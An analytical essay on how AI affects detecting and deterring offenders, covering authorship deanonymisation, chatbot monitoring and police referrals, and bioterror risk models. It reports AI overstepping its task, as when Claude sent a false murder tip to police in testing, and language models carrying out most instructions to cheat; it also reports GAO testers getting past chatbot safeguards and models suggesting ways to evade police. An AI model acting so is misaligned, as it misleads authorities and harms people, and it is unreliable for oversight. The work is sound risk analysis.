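Rewriting clearly helps, but for most of these texts the writer still has a substantial chance of being identified. The defence may also be weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers did not run Fable 5.2, their best identifier, on the rewritten texts. Average figures also hide differences between people, the subject of *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), and a plotter can't easily tell whether rewriting would protect him.

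What people write about can identify them even if their style doesn't. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the names and links, summarised what each person had revealed about work, places and interests, and asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent identified 226 of them (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. Rewording their posts would not have protected these people, because the agent worked from facts about their lives.

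Lermen and colleagues warn that their subjects were much easier to find than most people who use pseudonyms. Someone who links an account to a real name isn't trying to hide, and a careful plotter would reveal less. The researchers also tested the agent on genuinely anonymous interviews with 33 scientists, and judged that it had correctly identified nine of them.

The errors matter to the police as much as the successes. On public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25 per cent for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those answers were right. If the same rates held for 1,000 anonymous threats, the police would get 250 names, including those of about 30 innocent people. The names would be good leads but very poor grounds for an arrest. An offender could add to the errors by imitating someone else. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users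 it could recognise, with two imitations per account. For 45 per cent of the accounts, the model then attributed at least one of the two to the user being imitated.

Rewriting a text with AI may itself leave a trace. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 identified the correct developer for 98 per cent of texts that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written from scratch. They did not test human texts that a model had reworded, but if the method also works on those, investigators could use a disguised letter to identify which company to ask for records.

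### Letting software do it

Software agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as sending messages or filling in forms. They can separate a person from an act, because the person need not be present or have asked for exactly what the software did. Intent is harder to prove when the person did not ask for the specific act. If a man tells an agent to make as much money as it can and it defrauds someone, a prosecutor may have to show that he wanted or expected fraud.

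Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes a harmless case in which Claude submitted a false tip through a form on a police website about unsolved murders. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. If a false tip like this had named a real person, investigators would have had to find out who, if anyone, wanted it sent.

The best evidence on how delegation affects people's behaviour comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Participants received one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person would earn about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

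In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine:

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By turning a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

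A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who delegated. Honesty fell furthest when people could get the machine to cheat without spelling out the lie. It also fell when they had to spell it out, which the researchers had not expected.

Later studies used ordinary written instructions, and people asked for similar things from machines and humans. About a quarter requested some cheating in the die-roll task, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for machines. In a task about declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare 83 per cent of it and humans to declare 85 per cent. So the vagueness of an instruction seems to matter more than whether it goes to a machine.

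The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while the four language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. All four models are now old, and explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance, so the exact figures probably don't describe current models.

These results are fairly directly relevant to petty fraud. Other research has linked the die-roll task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, and a fraudster may well prefer not to know exactly how his software makes money. The results are much less relevant to violence. The participants risked no punishment, gained a few cents and hurt nobody they could see. Presumably they were held back by the discomfort of feeling dishonest, which a vague instruction relieves. Someone who has decided to kill strangers has already overcome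 a far stronger objection. He also usually wants the deaths, so he gains little from being able to tell himself that he never asked for them.

The refusals may be more relevant than the cheating. If people turn down paid requests to lie about a die roll, many more would presumably refuse to help with a massacre, and any of them could go to the police. A plotter who asks an AI instead avoids that risk if the AI complies and nobody reads the request.

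Delegating to an AI agent can also make intent easier to prove. A spoken hint to a human accomplice leaves only the accomplice's memory as evidence, while an agent needs instructions, which its operator may store along with a record of every step it took. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people, but they did not measure this.

### Sorting evidence

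Software could have compared the customs list that included Anders Breivik with other registers at almost no cost. That might not have stopped him, but it would have removed one reason the authorities missed him.

Digital evidence creates a similar backlog. After an arrest, investigators often must work out who did what and when from phones, computers and online accounts. *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (2025) describes this work as slow and, when done by hand, prone to errors that can make investigators miss critical information. *ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model for digital investigators that runs on local machines, so evidence need not go to an outside company. Neither paper shows that police forces solve more crimes with such tools, so the case for AI here rests on the plausible idea that unread evidence holds investigations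 back.

AI could also worsen the backlog of tips. Kaczynski's essay drew thousands from the public, and software that can write a convincing tip in seconds could produce far more, either because someone wants to mislead the police or because an AI agent makes a mistake.

### Tracing an engineered organism

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters lasted nearly a decade and cost $100 million, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*. At the time, sequencing the bacterium's genome satisfactorily would have cost $500,000. Sequencing is now far cheaper, and researchers have trained software to infer who designed a piece of engineered DNA. This works because genetic engineers must choose among many ways to do the same thing, and a laboratory's habitual choices show in the DNA it designs.

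*Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 public competition that tested how well software can identify the laboratory that engineered a piece of DNA. The data consisted of almost 82,000 plasmids, small DNA molecules widely used in genetic engineering, and the software had to assign each one to one of 1,314 categories, nearly all of them single laboratories. The winning entry's first guess was right 82 per cent of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right answer 95 per cent of the time. A combination of the winning entries could exclude about 87 per cent of the categories, leaving 177, and still keep the right one 99 per cent of the time. But the competition models were often overconfident, and Crook and colleagues trust the order of the guesses more than their probabilities.

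A real attack would be much harder to trace. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes that few engineered pathogens have public genomes to learn from, and that laboratories working with the most dangerous organisms don't contribute to the database of plasmids. Some methods leave no detectable signature, and a skilled attacker might plant a false one. The article concludes that investigators will probably need other evidence, such as where an outbreak began.

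Attribution software is more likely to help identify a professional like Bruce Ivins, or a state programme, than the lone amateurs whom AI might make capable of an attack. It recognises laboratories from their earlier work, and someone in a private laboratory may have none on file. In the scenario Righetti models, the attacker builds a known virus, and a faithful copy would contain few design choices of his own.

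The Bulletin expects tracing to deter attackers as well as identify them. It could deter someone who hopes to escape, if he has heard of the method and believes it works. It can't prevent the first release, and nobody has measured whether it deters anyone.

### What still has to happen in the physical world

A chatbot can describe equipment, but someone still has to buy it, take delivery and store it. Sellers, neighbours, relatives and customs officers can notice these steps even if the planning was private. Glazzard and co-authors add that chemical, biological and radiological weapons still require a great deal of skill and knowledge, which usually means practice with real materials.

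AI could nevertheless reduce physical traces, without hiding any, by shortening the work. Suppose each week of practical preparation carries a 2 per cent chance that somebody notices and alerts the police. The chance of discovery is 41 per cent over 26 weeks, but 18 per cent if better advice cuts the work to 10 weeks. Good advice could also prevent accidents like the one that exposed a European plotter, who was injured while testing a device.

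The same advice may bring in people who would never have got as far as buying anything, and beginners make more mistakes. Suppose ten careful plotters each have an 18 per cent chance of discovery. The police find about two of them, and about eight get through. If AI adds twenty clumsy plotters, each with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the police find about twelve of the thirty. That is a larger share than before, but the number who get through rises to about eighteen.

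Online crime has fewer physical steps, so detecting it depends more on traces that AI can affect. But a fraudster still has to get the money into an account or currency he can spend, and using AI to rewrite his e-mails does not hide the payment.

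## Do AI services make offenders easier to catch?

Someone who plans an attack with a hosted chatbot leaves a record of the plan with the company that runs it. The company may notice the plan and warn the police in time to stop the attack, which raises i, the chance of interception. The police may also ask for the conversations later, once they have a suspect, which mostly raises r, the chance of arrest after an act.

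### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence on ChatGPT. Software monitors what users write and how they behave. When it flags an account, trained staff review the conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. Banned users can appeal.

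Staff investigate only a small number of cases this closely. They rate the risk against fixed criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the hard cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date. But the imminence test suits slow plots poorly, because someone six months from finishing a virus may be a credible danger without being an imminent one in the ordinary sense.

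OpenAI does not report most bans to the police. A banned plotter loses a tool, but he also learns that somebody has noticed him. He can then open another account, try another company or become more careful.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so OpenAI would make less than one referral a year per million weekly users.

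OpenAI reports suspected child sexual exploitation far more often than suspected murder plots, and sent 126,597 such reports to the US clearing house for these cases in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report abuse material they find, but OpenAI chooses whether to report a suspected plot. Software can also recognise copies of known abuse images by comparing them with a list, and no such list exists for murder plots.

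### When the police ask for records

American police need a subpoena or court order to get a user's name, email address or payment details from OpenAI, and a search warrant to get the user's conversations. Police in other countries often have to request data through their own government. OpenAI may disclose data without a court's involvement if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In other cases, it tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or telling the user could cause harm.

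Every request must identify a specific account, so the police can't use this route to ask which users have been discussing anthrax. They need a suspect first, and they need to act quickly because OpenAI does not promise to keep records that nobody has asked it to preserve.

The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three half-year periods.

| Period | Account details | Conversations | Emergency requests |
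| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for users' conversations rose elevenfold in about 18 months, from 13 in its report for late 2024 to 146 in *Trust & transparency*. Some of that growth must be due to ChatGPT having more users, and some is probably due to detectives learning that chatbots keep records. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for conversations, but only one of the ten emergency requests.

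These numbers are very small, at about one request for conversations per six million weekly users in early 2026, and they cover every kind of crime. They leave out American national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a range (0 to 249 in late 2025). The counts also understate how often chats become evidence, because police who can open a suspect's phone may be able to read the chats without asking OpenAI.

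### Tumbler Ridge and Las Vegas

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a Canadian teenager. Staff reviewed it, banned the user and considered referring the case to police, but decided they had not seen "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government two weeks later that the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account now. She attributed this to more flexible criteria that OpenAI had begun to develop with outside experts "several months ago". That suggests the company had loosened its referral criteria after the ban but before the shooting. If so, rechecking accounts it had already banned might have led OpenAI to alert the police in time.

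The ban did not cut off the teenager's access to ChatGPT, because the teenager had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the teenager was publicly named as the killer.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. It would have given the police about eight months' warning but no evidence of an imminent plan. The Norwegian security service had Anders Breivik's name for about eight months and did nothing with it, and the Southport murderer had been referred to prevention programmes three times. Still, one company's employees had more to go on than the Norwegian officials did, because they had read this teenager's words and been worried enough to discuss calling the police.

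Investigators read the Las Vegas Cybertruck attacker's chat logs only after he died, so the logs had no effect on the harm he caused. Similar records could be much more useful against a serial bomber or a fraudster, because they could help investigators catch the offender before the next crime.

### Arrests after a referral

The best-known referral by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, led to an arrest in Florida in October 2026. A woman had allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and later mentioned getting a new gun. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), Anthropic's human review team flagged the conversation and reported it. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026).

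People at Anthropic decided to call the police in that case. Claude's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, by contrast, was an unintended action by the model, which happened during testing according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts that case as one of two voluntary referrals the company made within six weeks. In the other, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

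OpenAI offered two news stories as evidence that its referrals work. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. In the other, a Brazilian farmer had allegedly talked over two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before going home with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

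These cases are hard to count as prevented attacks, because no court has yet heard what most of these users intended. If the allegations are true, though, the farmer's case is close to what referrals are meant to achieve. He had named a victim and returned to the subject for weeks, and the warning reached another country before anyone was hurt.

In several of the publicised cases, the user wrote about violence against an identifiable target, which is about the easiest kind of misuse to detect. Software and staff have much less to notice when someone asks a long series of dry technical questions and never mentions wanting to hurt anyone. The arrests show that companies can catch people who announce their intentions to a chatbot, but they are weak evidence that companies can catch careful plotters, who are the most likely to build an unusual weapon.

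A referral also leads to an arrest only if police are willing and able to act on it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A company can ban such users, but there may be no police force that will arrest them.

### Why refusal tests don't measure detection

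Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, keeps a list of public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. According to the group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the list had more than 30 cases by July 2026, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list shows that attackers use these tools, but we can't use it to estimate what share of plotters the companies notice, because a plot that ends quietly after a referral may never become public, and an attacker's use of AI may also never become public if nobody checks his devices.

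The organisation tested 27 models using almost 2,500 prompts, and about a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and another 15 per cent of responses began with a refusal but then supplied the content. When the testers described a request as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content was the same.

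Detection depends on what happens to the account after the model answers. A model may refuse a request that no employee ever sees, or it may give a plotter some help while the company's software flags the conversation, which leads to a report to the police. A company could therefore do well on a refusal test and never report anyone. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in one such test, by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. Discouraging a teenager is worth doing, but it doesn't alert anyone to the danger he may pose.

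Refusals could even reduce detection. A user whose first question is refused may leave at once, having written only one suspicious sentence. If he had stayed for two months, as the Brazilian farmer did, reviewers would have had far more evidence. This doesn't justify answering questions about bombs, because the answers would help the user and the police might not stop him. But refusals and detection can interfere with each other, so a risk model should not simply add up their separate effects.

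Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, came closer to testing detection when they obtained the bombing and power grid plans Meyer described. In April 2026 they randomly assigned each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to one of the two scenarios and ran the experiment once on each. Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. ABC News reported that both platforms in the bombing scenario also suggested ways to avoid police attention.

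GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. The companies' systems did detect something, but a suspension can be entirely automatic, so it doesn't show that an employee read the conversation or that anyone considered calling the police.

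Four accounts would also be too few to measure a referral rate. If the companies had referred none of them, the true rate could still have been as high as 53 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. The investigators finished within hours, whereas a real plotter may talk to a chatbot for months, as the Finnish school attacker did, giving a company many more chances to notice. A proper test would run dozens of imitation plotters, novelists and chemistry students over several weeks and record which accounts reached a human reviewer and which reached the police. Such a test could also check the companies' claim to the GAO that they have improved their safeguards since the spring.

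### A hundred thousand false alarms

Monitoring software has the same problem as a psychological test for future killers, because almost everyone it checks is harmless. Suppose a billion people use a service in a year and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The software flags 90 per cent of the plotters and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Staff then read every flagged conversation and refer 80 per cent of the plotters and 1 per cent of the others. All these figures are invented except the number of users, which is roughly right for ChatGPT.

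| Stage | Plotters | Other people | Share who are plotters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred to the police | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

If the software reported people directly, the police would receive more than 100 innocent names for every plotter and would soon stop reading the reports. Human review would prevent this, and it is affordable. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 17,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for ten people.

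So false alarms don't make monitoring pointless, but a lot depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they wrongly referred 5 per cent of innocent users instead of 1 per cent, they would send the police about seven innocent people for each plotter. I don't know which figure is more realistic. Reviewers see only text, and a thriller writer's questions can look a lot like a plotter's.

The error rate also depends on whether it counts people or conversations. The 0.01 per cent above is the share of people whom the software wrongly flags in a year. If it were the share of conversations, and each person had 100 conversations a year, the software would flag about ten million innocent people, roughly 100 times as many. A company that advertised a false-alarm rate without saying which it meant would leave readers unable to tell these two cases apart.

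The ratio of plotters to innocent people reported to the police looks much worse for the rarest plots. Righetti's attempt rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year, worldwide, to start an epidemic. If all of those plotters used the service and the other figures stayed the same, the police would receive reports on about two of them and 1,000 innocent people. A company would do better to search separately for work on dangerous viruses, because so few users ask detailed questions about it. Most of the people this search flagged would be biologists doing their jobs, and a reviewer would need some training in biology to tell them from plotters.

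OpenAI actually makes about 800 referrals a year, less than half the total in the table. Perhaps its reviewers are stricter than the hypothetical ones, or its software misses more, or fewer than 1,000 users are plotting anything. We can't tell which from the number of referrals alone. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 and every six months after that, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the numbers that would help, such as bans or referrals by country.

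### Privacy and mistakes

In the example, strangers read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and the police hear about 1,000 of them. People tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts, and most of the 100,000 would never know that someone had read their conversations. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user data and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

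A mistaken referral is much more serious. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a film script, or who was in a mental health crisis and had no plan to hurt anyone else. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom over a few weeks of typing. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is fair whether or not he is guilty, because someone planning a crime and someone writing a story could ask the same questions, and the replies would often show which it was.

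How much monitoring is acceptable depends on what it prevents, and the only public evidence of that is a few arrests. It also depends on what plotters would have done otherwise. In the studies of lone actors, friends and relatives who heard about a plan often did nothing. A company that reads a plan isn't loyal to the plotter or afraid of him, so it might report a larger share of the warnings it notices. But its reviewers, unlike a friend, don't know whether he is someone who jokes about murder.

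### Moving to models that nobody monitors

A plotter who learns that a company reads conversations can switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where the company has no record of what he types. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that prevention in one place shifts the crime, or the preparation for it, somewhere else. Free tools can also remove the safety training from open-weight models. The two models modified this way that Tech Against Terrorism tested complied with 89 and 100 per cent of its requests.

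Whether displacement cancels out the benefit of monitoring depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose 60 plotters use a monitored chatbot, and without monitoring each would have a 10 per cent chance of success. Six attacks would succeed. If referrals enable the police to stop 20 per cent of the plots, the number falls to 4.8. Now suppose that half of the plotters switch to a private model:

- If the private model helps them just as much, 5.4 attacks succeed, so half of the benefit has gone.
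- If it is less capable and gives them only a 6 per cent chance, 4.2 succeed, which is better than if they had stayed.
- If it helps more, because it never refuses, and gives them a 15 per cent chance, 6.9 succeed. Monitoring has then made things worse.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and the largest need expensive computers. A plotter who switches to an open-weight model for a difficult project, such as building a virus, could therefore end up in the second situation. A simple attack doesn't require the best model, and it may matter more to the plotter that a model stripped of its safeguards never refuses.

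Most known attackers have made little effort to hide. Few of the lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied protected their data, and some attackers have typed incriminating questions into ChatGPT. That suggests many plotters would keep using monitored services. Those who switched would tend to be more careful and technically able, so the plotters who remained would be less dangerous on average than before. A company could then report a steady number of referrals even though the people it most needed to find had left.

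Switching to another hosted service takes a few minutes and no technical skill. This makes it easier than running a private model, and probably the more likely form of displacement for an impulsive teenager. A banned user who moves to a competitor starts with a clean record unless the two companies share information about him.

### Do users know that companies report them?

Referrals can deter only the plotters who know about them. Suppose referrals raise a plotter's true chance of being caught from 30 to 40 per cent, but only a quarter of plotters know that companies make them. Even if those who know judge the risk correctly, the average perceived chance rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

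The Florida woman reportedly treated Claude as a "diary", which people don't usually expect anyone else to read. Her case is weak evidence of what other users believe, and the news coverage of it will have changed some of their minds. Constantin (2026), for example, reported it on a technology news site under the headline *‘You are never truly anonymous’*.

OpenAI is also making its monitoring more visible. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that it might temporarily pause the account if this kept happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). When a chat ends this way, the user knows his messages have been flagged, which may stop an angry person from going further but may also teach a determined one which words to avoid.

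Publicity has another drawback. Some people who have violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them would rather talk to a chatbot than to a doctor. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to calm such users and direct them to help. If they fear a visit from the police, some will stop talking to it, including a few whom it might have dissuaded from violence.

The effect of publicity on plotters depends on whether they abandon their plans or only switch models. Suppose 100 plotters use a monitored chatbot without knowing that the company reports people, and referrals lead the police to 20 of them. If all 100 find out, and those who continue move to private models that help them equally well, the police lose those 20 interceptions. Publicity then reduces the number of attacks only if more than 20 plotters abandon their plans. Nobody knows how many would, because the terrorists' memoirs come from people who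 went ahead.

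## How far do risk estimates move when detection and deterrence are allowed to vary?

Nobody knows how many plotters would give up if they thought the police were more likely to catch them. Changing only the detection and attempt terms in a published risk model still shows how much the answer could matter. Righetti's AI scenario suits this because he gives a value for every step. The results below are illustrations calculated from his point values, not his own findings or forecasts.

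### Reworking the AI scenario

For each group, the calculation multiplies the number of people by laboratory success, operational success and the attempt rate:

- Biology PhDs: 150,000 × 0.40 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million = 0.0121 releases a year
- STEM graduates: 20 million × 0.11 × 0.26 × 0.06 per million = 0.0343 releases a year
- Others: 200 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.02 per million = 0.0104 releases a year

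The total is 0.0568 releases a year, or about one every 18 years. One release in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.0568 × 0.2, or 1.1 per cent. Righetti's simulations gave 1.05 per cent.

The same method gives about 28,000 deaths a year (1.1 per cent of 2.5 million), twice the 14,000 he reports. His figure is probably the median of the simulations. A few enormous epidemics raise the average a lot but hardly affect the median. The comparisons here therefore use the chance of an epidemic rather than the death toll.

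Attempt rates and operational success change in the table, but laboratory success stays the same. "Novices" are the STEM graduates and the others. The middle columns show expected releases per 100 years, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Change to the AI scenario | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
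| None | 1.21 | 3.43 | 1.04 | 5.68 | 1.1% |
| Novices' attempt rates stay where they were without AI (0.03 and 0.01 per million) | 1.21 | 1.72 | 0.52 | 3.44 | 0.7% |
| Everyone's attempt rate halves | 0.60 | 1.72 | 0.52 | 2.84 | 0.6% |
| Novices' operational success doubles, from 26% to 52% | 1.21 | 6.86 | 2.08 | 10.15 | 2.0% |
| Novices' operational success doubles, and so do their attempt rates (to 0.12 and 0.04 per million) | 1.21 | 13.73 | 4.16 | 19.09 | 3.8% |

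A laboratory uplift study would give the same result in all five cases, yet the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest.

Better concealment alone may not double operational success, because the 26 per cent figure excludes people whose equipment fails as well as people the police stop. If the police now stop 30 per cent of novices' plots, perfect concealment would raise operational success only to 37 per cent (0.26 / 0.7) and the chance of an epidemic to 1.5 per cent. Concealment alone could raise operational success to 52 per cent only if the police now stop at least half of these plots. Otherwise, AI would also have to help with the other practical obstacles.

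An error in the measured uplift affects the risk estimate about as much as an error in operational success. If AI enabled an extra 20 per cent, rather than 10 per cent, of STEM graduates to build the virus, the chance of an epidemic would be 1.8 per cent.

Laboratory ability is still the largest single influence in the scenario. Without AI, the yearly chance is 0.16 per cent. Raising only the attempt rates increases it to 0.20 per cent, while raising only laboratory success increases it to 0.69 per cent. Raising both increases it to 1.14 per cent. This joint increase is about 0.4 percentage points larger than the two separate increases added together, because more willingness adds little risk when hardly anyone has the ability.

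When factors multiply, Murray and colleagues assign each one a share of the total change in proportion to the logarithm of its increase. Among STEM graduates, laboratory success rises elevenfold and the attempt rate doubles, so by this method, ability accounts for 78 per cent of the change and willingness for 22 per cent. In the last row of the table, ability's share falls to 54 per cent.

In one published set of cybercrime models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Language models stood in for experts, and the several reasons they generated for this included a greater risk of detection by law enforcement. An assumption about law enforcement has therefore already affected a published estimate. But the assumption appears only in the explanation for the estimate, so readers who disagree with it can't change it and see how the estimate moves.

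### When only some attackers care about capture

Halving everyone's attempt rate is crude, because some attackers don't care whether the police catch them. Let d be the share of attempts that come from people who do respond to the risk. Their perceived chance of capture was c₀ and is now c, and ε is their elasticity. The new attempt rate is then

a = a₀ × [(1 − d) + d × (c / c₀)^ε]

The first term in the square brackets covers the people who attack regardless of their perceived chance of capture. With ε at −1, halving that chance doubles the attempts by everyone else. If d is 0.5, the brackets come to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and attempts rise by 50 per cent. If d is 0.1, they come to 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and attempts rise by 10 per cent. If attempts rise this much in all three groups in the AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic goes from 1.14 per cent to 1.70 per cent when d is 0.5,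 or to 1.25 per cent when d is 0.1.

The table shows how much attempts rise when the perceived chance of capture halves.

| Share who respond (d) | ε = −0.5 | ε = −1 | ε = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 50% | 150% |

For small changes, the elasticity of the whole group is d × ε. An elasticity measured across a whole group, such as the one from the Danish DNA study, already includes the people who don't respond. Using it as ε would count them twice.

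The formula works only for moderate changes in c. As c approaches zero, it predicts an unlimited number of attempts, although the number of people who want to commit a massacre is limited. Attempts can also never fall by more than the share d, however good the police become.

It is harder to estimate d than to use it, because people deterred by fear of capture rarely appear in the record. Suppose two people a year attack whatever the risk, and another 100 would attack if they thought the chance of capture was below 20 per cent. If they all believe it is 50 per cent, only the two attack. An analyst working from past attacks would set d at zero and predict that a tool for hiding has no effect. But if the tool convinced the other 100 that the chance was 10 per cent, they would attack too, and the prediction would be badly wrong. The figure of 100 is invented. The real number could be zero, but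 we can't determine it from a record of past attackers.

The usual descriptions of attackers don't help either. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that AI developers should specify which attackers they are worried about before they test a model. The six attributes in the proposed profile cover technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They don't cover how easily an attacker is deterred, so someone willing to die in prison and someone who would drop the plan after a single police visit could have identical profiles.

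### Skill, caution and concealment

All these calculations use averages for large groups, which are misleading if the people who can do the technical work are also unusually good at hiding it. Suppose 1,000 people plot an attack, and 100 of them are much more capable than the rest.

| | Plotters | Could build the weapon | Would then succeed operationally | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
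| Able | 100 | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 1% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Estimate from the averages | 1,000 | 5.9% | 24% | 14 |

The true total is about 32, more than twice the total calculated from the averages. Righetti warned his reviewers about the error of using averages here. The correct multiplier is the chance of operational success among people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, which in this case is 54 per cent. He adds that the correction disappears if laboratory success is mostly luck, because people who succeed by luck are no better than anyone else at hiding.

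But the 54 per cent is no longer correct once plotters can use AI. If a chatbot raises the ordinary plotters' chance of building the weapon to 11 per cent, 99 of them can build it instead of 9. About 20 of those 99 succeed operationally, so total successes rise from 32 to 50. An analyst who kept the 54 per cent would predict 80. The gap of 30 is the selection effect, which Righetti assumes AI's operational help will cancel. To do so in this example, that help would have to raise the ordinary plotters' operational success rate from 20 to about 51 per cent.

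The correlation could also be negative if, as one reviewer suggested, good scientists are terrible at security. If the 100 able plotters had only a 10 per cent chance of operational success, they would carry out 5 attacks instead of 30. Advice on hiding would then be most dangerous when given to experts, who need no help in the laboratory. The European figures on attackers with military experience support a positive correlation, but soldiers have different skills from biologists.

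Fear of capture may also vary with skill, since someone with a good career has more to lose from an arrest. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, one partly because such people probably do better financially. Two argued the opposite. If half of the attempts by biology PhDs came from people who respond to the risk of capture, and nobody else responded, halving the perceived chance of capture would raise the risk of misuse by 37 per cent in the scenario without AI. With AI, it would rise by only 11 per cent, because novices then account for most of the risk.

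People who worry about capture probably also take more care to avoid it. Suppose 50 reckless plotters each have a 20 per cent chance of success and 50 cautious ones a 40 per cent chance, for a total of 30 successful attacks. If a lower risk of capture doubles the number of cautious plotters, attempts rise by 50 per cent but successful attacks rise by 67 per cent, to 50. The formula for a would not reflect this difference because it counts all attempts alike.

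### The same ability with and without monitoring

A hosted model and an open-weight model can be equally good at biology while a company reads only the hosted model's conversations. This comparison is fairly realistic, because on some tests open-weight models come very close to the best hosted ones. Zhang cites a test of practical laboratory knowledge from August 2025, in which OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model.

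Righetti's scenario leaves out safeguards, so its 1.14 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic applies to an unmonitored model. Suppose the police stop 30 per cent of novices' plots that use such a model, but 50 per cent of those that use an equally capable hosted service that reports users. The 50 per cent is invented and probably generous. Under these assumptions, novices' operational success rate is multiplied by 0.5 / 0.7, and the yearly chance of an epidemic falls to 0.88 per cent, even if nobody is deterred.

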